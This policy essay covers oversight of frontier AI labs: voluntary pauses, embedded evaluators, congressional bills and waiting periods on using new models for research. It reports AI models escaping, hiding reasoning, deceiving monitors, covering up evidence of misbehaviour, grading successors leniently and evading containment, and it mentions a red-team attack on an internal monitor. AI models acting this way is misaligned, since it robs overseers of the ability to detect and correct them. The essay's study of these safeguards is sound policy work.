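OpenAI's September pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop its most advanced work for eleven days and then resume, so a short pause ordered by a government would be technically possible. It is much weaker evidence that a government could make a developer pause. OpenAI decided when to stop, what the pause covered, and the conditions for resuming, which were validated fixes and further adversarial testing. It also judged whether it had met those conditions. The public learned of the pause around 25 September, when it was almost half over.

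Outsiders may have had some indirect influence. The August pause came after weeks of bad publicity, and by September the Senate was investigating. But the second pause began on the day of the escape, before the public knew about it, so OpenAI evidently had its own reasons to stop. It might be less willing to stop again if a rival were about to overtake it and nobody outside were paying attention.

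The 35-second figure measures the time between an order and its effect, which the delay formula leaves out. In the illustration, outsiders spend 180 days finding out about a problem and deciding what to do, so shortening the last step from hours to seconds makes almost no difference to them. The faster shutdown matters a great deal to OpenAI's staff, who may have only minutes to stop an agent from breaking into another company. The figure comes from OpenAI itself, and September's failed shutdown is a good reason to test it. Stopping a job's output leaves the model intact, so the company can run it again later.

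Some of OpenAI's other changes could be more useful to outsiders. The company now requires a review before staff can use a model that was previously limited to research, and another before release. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Kwon and Casper had worried that an internal model might never reach an obvious moment for intervention. These reviews create several such moments, although only the company currently decides what happens at each one.

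A voluntary pause also leaves competitors free to continue. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its models, but outsiders had no easy way to check. A government could apply the same order to both companies, or impose a speed limit on all developers, which no developer can do alone.

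Outsiders did not stop the internal use of a model in either of OpenAI's pauses. A drill would provide better evidence of whether they could. An official could choose a running job without warning, order the company to stop it, and record how long the company took to comply. The official could then check whether the same model was still running elsewhere.

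## Giving evaluators and regulators access inside the companies

An official running such a drill would need to know which jobs were in progress and which models they used. Quarterly summaries do not include this, so someone from outside would have to look at the company's systems. Developers, legislators and safety campaigners now all say they want outsiders to have more access, but they use "access" to mean anything from a written answer to a desk in the company's office.

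### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an outsider asks what a model can do or how staff use it, and the company answers. The outsider can do little to check the answer. California and New York require written reports of this kind.

At the second level, an evaluator uses a finished model, usually shortly before release. METR published the results of such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The US Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the models' security implications before release. By the time a finished model is tested, the company may have spent months using it to build the next one.

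The third level adds access to internal models and the logs of their actions. METR had part of this access at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, when its investigators could read transcripts but could not query the research model. Logs can reveal problems that nobody thought to report. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's AI agent that was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault when they saw the access logs, but they made no official record of it because no rule required one. An auditor who had asked only for a list of past incidents would not have learned about it.

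At the fourth level, evaluators work inside the company. They can talk to staff, follow decisions as managers make them, and ask for logs the company had not thought to offer. At the fifth level, evaluators can halt work. None of the evaluators now working with frontier developers is known to have this power.

| Level of access | Premise it answers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Premise 3, weakly | A way to check the answers |
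| Use of a finished model | Premise 2, in part | Earlier internal use, and models the company never releases |
| Use of internal models and logs | Premises 2 and 3 | Anything the company leaves out or never recorded |
| Presence in the company | Premise 3, and slow detection under premise 4 | A way to make the company act |
| Power to halt work | The rest of premise 4 | Knowledge of when to use it |

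Nothing in the table addresses premise 1. A company with evaluators in every office could still use unreleased models to help build each new one. Its development loop would be less closed, though, because outsiders would have access between generations.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.

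Access to training matters a great deal in a closed loop. If model N gives its successor slightly higher scores for hiding failed attempts, someone testing the finished successor may notice the habit but will struggle to find its cause. An evaluator present during training can inspect the scores that encouraged it.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

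Next, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged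 material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in the summer, when OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate. How well they work will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. METR published its heavily redacted assessment of research acceleration three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, so METR may have done the work under older terms. If later reports are as heavily redacted, readers will have reason to doubt that the new categories are narrow.

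METR told readers that the redactions affected important evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's judgement, although they cannot examine the evidence themselves.

### Who pays the evaluators and who can remove them

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold shares in the company they assess. But it is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else could assign the evaluators, so a company could not punish a harsh report by cancelling the evaluator's contract.

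Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fees. However, it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. METR takes no payment from developers and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent either. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges regards METR's free use of developers' models as a financial tie, and traces $10 million of METR's funding through the RAND Corporation to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there.

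None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. Its findings on Anthropic's research speed-up were less reassuring than the company's public wording. But Gyges is right that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to step aside. That standard will be hard to meet in a small field where most experts know each other, which is a reason to use several evaluators with different funders.

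Gyges's point about removal is harder to answer. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can withdraw the invitation at any time. METR's right to publish provides some protection, because expelling it just before a critical report would look very bad. That protection would be weaker if Anthropic could wait until no critical report was due and then say it had found a better partner.

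### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside employees at banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. They read internal reports, question managers and tell the bank what to fix. If the bank does not comply, the agency can issue a formal order or impose a fine.

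There is fairly good evidence that bank supervision helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that got different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Federal Reserve supervises banks by district, and the largest banks in a district get more of its supervisors' time, so a bank may get more attention than a similar one elsewhere simply because its neighbours are smaller. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study did not isolate the effect of giving supervisors a desk inside the bank.

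Supervisors can also restrain a very large company for years. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing larger than it had been at the end of 2017. It lifted the cap in 2025, when it was satisfied with the bank's reforms.

But examiners who work inside a company can still miss things. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades made by its London office, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left data about the trades out of its routine reports, and that the OCC had not followed up when the bank breached its own risk limits. An AI company could similarly omit a training run from its logs.

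Supervisors can also find problems without getting them fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, counted 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as at similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

The OCC gets most of its funding from fees paid by the banks it oversees, but a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a report. Before the financial crisis, though, a lender could sometimes change its regulator. In 2007, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to an agency with a reputation for leniency, and Congress later abolished that agency. If AI companies can choose among competing evaluators, they may also be tempted to pick lenient ones.

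Amodei's comparison with bank examiners fits the access evaluators have, but not their power to act on what they find. Bank examiners work for an agency that can make the company change, and METR's evaluators do not. However, METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential, so METR may tell the public more than an examiner would.

### Agreements that a company can end

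On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the agreement has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

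Amodei said in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedding evaluators. That seems to overstate what the signatories pledged, which, according to Anthropic, was to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A firm that visited once a year to inspect documents might count as an external auditor, but it probably wouldn't notice a strange pattern of grades during a training run.

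Most reporting on the accord emphasised how much it left to the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, at the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

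The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If they all comply, more outsiders will be working with these companies by the new year than ever before. What the auditors are allowed to see will matter more than whether a company has hired them.

Governments also depend on companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements. Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government can ask them to let its own agencies test a model first. The institute has no contract or statute that guarantees when it can test. If a company built a new model every 45 days and the institute had to wait 30 days for another government to finish testing, its findings would arrive when the company was about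 to move on to the next model.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups said that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The groups wanted mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and said that it would take legislation to make every company accept them.

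### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees as well as managers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

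Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send a document the company had not cleared.

Either way, the remaining staff may become more cautious. An engineer who is unsure whether an answer is allowed will probably give a shorter one or refer the evaluator to a manager. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues should help if employees believe they will not be punished for following it. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator in advance, would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

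The law provides little protection for employees who take concerns to private evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or particular people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators. An employee who tells METR about a danger may therefore be less well protected than one who tells the government.

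OpenAI has given METR some access. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

Companies have good reasons to worry about protecting their secrets. An evaluator who works at several developers will learn valuable things about each of them, and attackers may find it easier to steal from the evaluator than from the developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information either time. Having evaluators work on the company's own laptops reduces the risk of theft, because the files need not leave the company's systems. Evaluators can still remember what they read, so they may also need limits on which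 competitors they can join afterwards.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress would require some of this access. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would examine models | Main powers | When the government could act |
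|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | During development or deployment, under the July version |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Licensing | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, emergency halts and blocking release | Before internal or external deployment |

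The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original bill in July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to FAI, a think tank, this version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally backed, would no longer override stronger state laws.

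Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill's licence requirement for releasing a model is a strong power over products, but a company that never releases a model would not need a licence. Unless other parts of the bill cover internal use, it has the same gap as the older Senate bill that bans deployment outside the developer's custody.

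The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address closed-loop development. Government evaluators would test a model before staff began to use it, creating a chance to intervene whether or not the model was ever released. Evaluators on site could also see how staff were using a model without first having to prove that the law covered it, which would remove a circular requirement in existing law.

The draft goes further by letting the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties for violations and describes the proposal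 as a floor that states could build on.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. In 18 months, a company could build about three generations of models at a rate of one every 180 days, or twelve at one every 45 days. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Until then, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might have no evaluators inside the company to identify it.

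Embedding a small team first and writing detailed standards later would shorten this gap. Anthropic gave METR laptops and desks about five weeks after Amodei's commitment, if the commitment dates from around 10 September. A government would need longer to hire and vet people, but probably not 18 months to place a first team at each of the leading companies.

The companies will also try to influence what Congress passes. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Amodei took a firmer position in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should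 be mainly a floor and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. Legislators can welcome that position while keeping the earlier draft in mind.

### Staffing and politics

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to assess frontier models before release. It concludes that the requirement would have force only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Without enough staff and tools, the centre would either delay every release or approve models it had barely examined. Internal deployment would add to the work, because companies use more model versions internally than they release.

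Few evaluators are available to hire. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, of whom six are now at Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so placing six people at each would take 30 and leave METR with five for everything else. The OCC had ten times as many examiners at JPMorgan as METR has at Anthropic, and they still missed the London trades.

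The institute suggests that with so few developers, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. One public team could also compare what it saw at different companies. Private firms can probably hire faster and pay more, but the qualified people they hire are then unavailable to the government. The planned Accenture investment could increase the number of evaluators if it pays to train new ones, but could do much less if it mostly raises the salaries of existing ones.

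Government evaluators would bring a political risk that METR does not, because the same department would have people inside every leading developer and the power to block their models. An administration could use a safety review to delay a company whose chief executive had criticised it, or to help a favoured competitor. Officials might also want to use an unreleased model for their own purposes, such as surveillance, once they had accounts on the company's systems.

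Secrecy would make such abuse harder to detect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the US government was not publishing the rules of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and that smaller developers were unhappy. A company that does not know the rules cannot easily prove that officials have applied them unfairly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process. Congress could also let evaluators read logs and run agreed tests, but not use an unreleased model for other work.

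Private evaluators avoid some of these dangers but cannot compel a company to do anything. One possible compromise is for independent evaluators to examine the models and a public agency to decide how to respond, giving its reasons publicly. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts come close to this arrangement, but the evaluators would need access to internal models for it to work in a closed loop.

### False reassurance

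Access can also make people feel safer than they should. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of the science. A bank examiner can compare a loan book with decades of defaults, but nobody has a comparable record of which test results came before an AI catastrophe, so even a competent evaluator may not know how far to trust a reassuring score.

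Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which is one reason Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how evaluations go wrong. The records may be unreliable too, and an embedded evaluator would gain little from access to all of a company's logs if a model could edit them first. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record what models do as carefully as their most important security systems.

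Evaluators also need AI to get through the material. METR used Anthropic's models to assess Anthropic, which was practical, but this would be a poor way to look for a model that hides its faults, because that same model might be summarising the evidence. Using another developer's model would reduce the problem, unless both models had learned similar behaviour.

Companies could measure how much reassurance an evaluator provides by planting known faults. If staff hid 20 realistic examples of sabotage in a month's training logs and the evaluators found 12, the evaluators would have some idea of how many real cases of the same kind and difficulty they might be missing. Someone outside the company should choose the examples, since the company could pick easy ones.

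Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests are hard to repeat when only six outsiders can use the model. A second team could at least run the same tests without seeing the first team's results. If both teams found the same problem, a regulator would have good grounds to act. The model might be safe if neither found anything, but the tests might also have missed the same problem both times.

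## Waiting periods, speed limits and compulsory release

Evaluators can influence how a company uses a model only if they have time to examine it first. At present, a developer can finish training a model and start using it to develop the next one the same day. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait.

### What the waiting period forbids

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from routine uses of AI that are already years old, such as writing code to filter training data, to models building their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks the latter may be possible in the near future and that no company should do it.

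The waiting period would set a boundary between these extremes. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer could not use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the period substantially.

The restriction covers only one use of the model. The developer could still sell the model, test it or use it to answer customers' emails. It could keep building the next model with older tools. The wait would not by itself involve outsiders in the development process or keep humans involved in it. A company could wait 90 days without telling anyone about the model, then let it run research unsupervised.

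Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research. Safety and security work is exempt, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

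Fourteen days is short even for testing. It includes ten working days, but the EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 for most evaluations of serious risks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active testing. A 60-day wait would give evaluators about 43 working days, enough to repeat a worrying test and discuss the result with the company.

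### How much a wait slows a developer

Suppose a developer produces a new model every 120 days, and each model starts helping with its successor as soon as its own training ends. If all work on the successor stopped during a waiting period, a 14-day wait would lengthen each generation to 134 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210.

But the developer's staff would presumably keep working with the previous model. If they work at 80 per cent of the speed they could reach with the new one, they lose only a fifth of the waiting time:

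extra time per generation = W × (1 − s)

Here W is the length of the wait, and s is the speed of work with the older model as a fraction of the speed with the new one.

| Wait | Generation length if work stops | Generation length if work continues at 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 120 days |
| 14 days | 134 days | about 123 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 132 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 138 days |

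An official who needs 180 days to detect a problem and decide what to do would normally fall 1.5 generations behind this developer. If the developer had to wait 90 days but could keep working during the wait, the official would still fall 1.3 generations behind.

The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and the wait would matter more if each new model made a bigger difference to research. If staff worked only half as fast with the older model, a 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days per generation instead of 18. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a delay on research use has its largest effect if AI progress is about to accelerate sharply. People who doubt this will happen therefore have less reason to object.

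The group has also estimated the effect of Amodei's proposal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that with a wait of 60 to 90 days, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

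Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement may still achieve its stated purpose of giving Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

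A waiting period also does not slow progress that comes from more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's guess that AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Faster researchers can test more ideas, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power too. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and favours limits on the computing power that companies use for research.

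In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate limits on computing power for AI R&D as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the limits slow progress immediately while waiting periods bring longer-term benefits.

### Making release a condition

Patel supports the waiting period but would require the model to be publicly available throughout. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel thinks this would help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert governments to what is coming, and make it harder for one company to gather too much power.

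Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. A company could release a model in the morning and use it to develop the successor that afternoon. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough on its own. But it is clear and, in Brinton's view, would not badly damage companies' revenue or cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

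The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months, without compulsory release. It expects companies to then normally sell a model before using it for research. That seems likely if they have no better use for the model during the wait, but Anthropic has just paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and needs until 1 February to prepare it for release.

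| Rule | Earliest use in building a successor | Must the model be public by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | 15 January | No |
| Brinton's rule | 1 February | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | 2 March to 1 April | No |
| Patel's amendment | 2 May | Yes, for 90 days |
| AI Futures Project's nine months | 1 October | No |

Under Patel's amendment, the company can take as long as it likes to prepare its safeguards, or never release the model at all, but it can't use an unreleased model to build a successor. This partly answers the complaint that compulsory release would force dangerous models on the public. But the rule would give a company that is desperate to use its new model for research a reason to release it too early. A government with the power to block unsafe releases could limit that danger, and blocking a release would also block the research.

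Patel would allow the public version to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to overtake American companies during the wait. This weakens the test, because 90 days of public use will reveal little about how the model behaves when it trains other models for its developer if the public version refuses to train them. For example, users could not discover that it grades its successor too generously, though they might find that it lies about failed coding tasks.

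A company could also get round the rule by training the successor on the answers its public model gives customers during the 90 days, or by buying data that a contractor generated with that model. The AI Futures Project noticed this problem in a related scheme and proposes that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Patel's amendment would need a similar clause.

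### Is a model unfit for the public also unfit for research?

Patel's case for the amendment rests on an argument that Brinton shares. It has three premises:

1. A company should use a model to build its successor only if it can trust the model and the monitors that watch it.
2. Building a successor is more dangerous than serving the public, because a flaw can pass into a more capable model.
3. The problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are among those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

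A company that considers a model too dangerous to release should not use it to build the next one. Patel compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby.

The third premise is false as stated, since a company may hold a model back because it distrusts the users. A model might do exactly what people ask, hide nothing and know how to make a dangerous virus. Releasing it publicly would be reckless, but a few hundred vetted researchers might use it to write training code without much risk. A second model might reliably refuse to help with weapons but give its successor slightly higher marks when it conceals failed experiments. It could be fairly safe for the public to use but a bad choice for research.

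Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to notice a group of agents poisoning the data for future models. This is partly right, since both kinds of monitor have to read a large volume of output and may face a model that is trying to fool them. But recognising a conversation about viruses is a different task from recognising a subtle flaw in 10,000 lines of code, so a company could be good at one and bad at the other.

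The argument is much better when the company distrusts the model itself. Whether it applies depends on why the company is withholding the model:

| Reason for withholding | Does it also count against research use? |
|---|---|
| Strangers could use it for weapons or cyberattacks | Only a little, if the company vets its staff and prevents theft |
| Rivals could copy it | No, except that thieves may target it inside the company too |
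| It hides its reasoning or deceives monitors | Yes, strongly |
| It breaks out of test environments | Yes, strongly |
| It is not good enough at ordinary office tasks | No |

A company may have several reasons for not releasing a model, and will find some easier to admit than others. A regulator could require the company to state its reasons in writing before using the unreleased model for research, and have evaluators check them against the test results. A company that cited only the risk of misuse would then have to explain any evidence that the model had also deceived its monitors.

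### The case for keeping some models internal

People who would keep the strongest models inside companies worry most about misuse. They doubt that a model will refuse every time a determined user rephrases a request for help with a bioweapon, or that monitors will catch every failure. If safeguards stopped all but one in 100,000 such attempts, and 1,000 people made 200 attempts each, about two would succeed. For some weapons, one success could be catastrophic. Withdrawing a public model would not recover instructions that someone had already copied.

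When a model could be used for cyberattacks, it matters who gets access first. The limited release of Mythos Preview gave software maintainers a chance to repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Patel's amendment would have allowed this head start, but Anthropic could not have used the model for research until 90 days after a public release.

Copying concerns governments as well as companies. A rival can train its own model on a public model's answers, a technique called distillation. The AI Futures Project believes that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If so, compulsory release would give Chinese developers a better model to distill every few months. Withholding the models would make distillation harder, although someone could still steal them.

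The doubts Mills reported among staff have led to a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some employees think the control problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models entirely.

Some of the staff's fears do not support internal-only use. Mills's sources described hidden reasoning and models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Both are reasons to distrust the models anywhere, including in a data centre where they help train their successors. Anthropic has conceded that staying internal does not make a model safe, and it told Mills that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.

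Anthropic's current policy nevertheless allows the arrangement that Patel objects to. The company has paused general releases, but after 14 days it may use a new model to improve later ones. It says it paused releases because its misuse filters are not good enough, which does not by itself make a model unfit for research. But if the pause lasts several months while the company keeps developing new models, the gap between its internal and released models will grow.

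Mills mentions a middle course, in which companies would keep the strongest models but offer access through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business. This could provide much of the information that a full release would. If 100,000 approved users each hold ten conversations a day, a fault that appears once in a million conversations will turn up about once a day. Over 90 days that is about 90 chances to notice it, provided users understand what they have seen and their contracts let them publish it.

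But the company would choose the users, and could drop any who embarrassed it. Selected access also gives some businesses and laboratories better tools than their competitors have. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. An independent body could approve users against published criteria, which would reduce favouritism but leave most people without access.

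### Slowing down or stopping

Some critics think debating 14 or 90 days misses the point. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, had compared it to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After the November essay, Häggström changed Amodei's offer in the analogy to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

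Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would then delay that AI by 84 days if, as Häggström assumes, no progress happens during the waits. If work continued at 80 per cent of normal speed during the waits, the delay would be only about 17 days.

Häggström also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Others disagree about whether a company should stop unilaterally, and the blogger Scott Alexander has written an essay against doing so.

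On the same assumptions as before, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back about seven weeks a year, and a 14-day wait about eight days. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might lose its place among them within a year or two if it adopted the longer wait and its competitors did not. This is a fair argument for a law that binds everyone, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than, say, 30.

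Lifland supports a waiting period but thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Most of them may want something milder than a pause. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to the car.

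The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could impose a pause by making developers use all their computing power to serve customers. Developers would keep earning money from existing models but have no chips left to train new ones. They might prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

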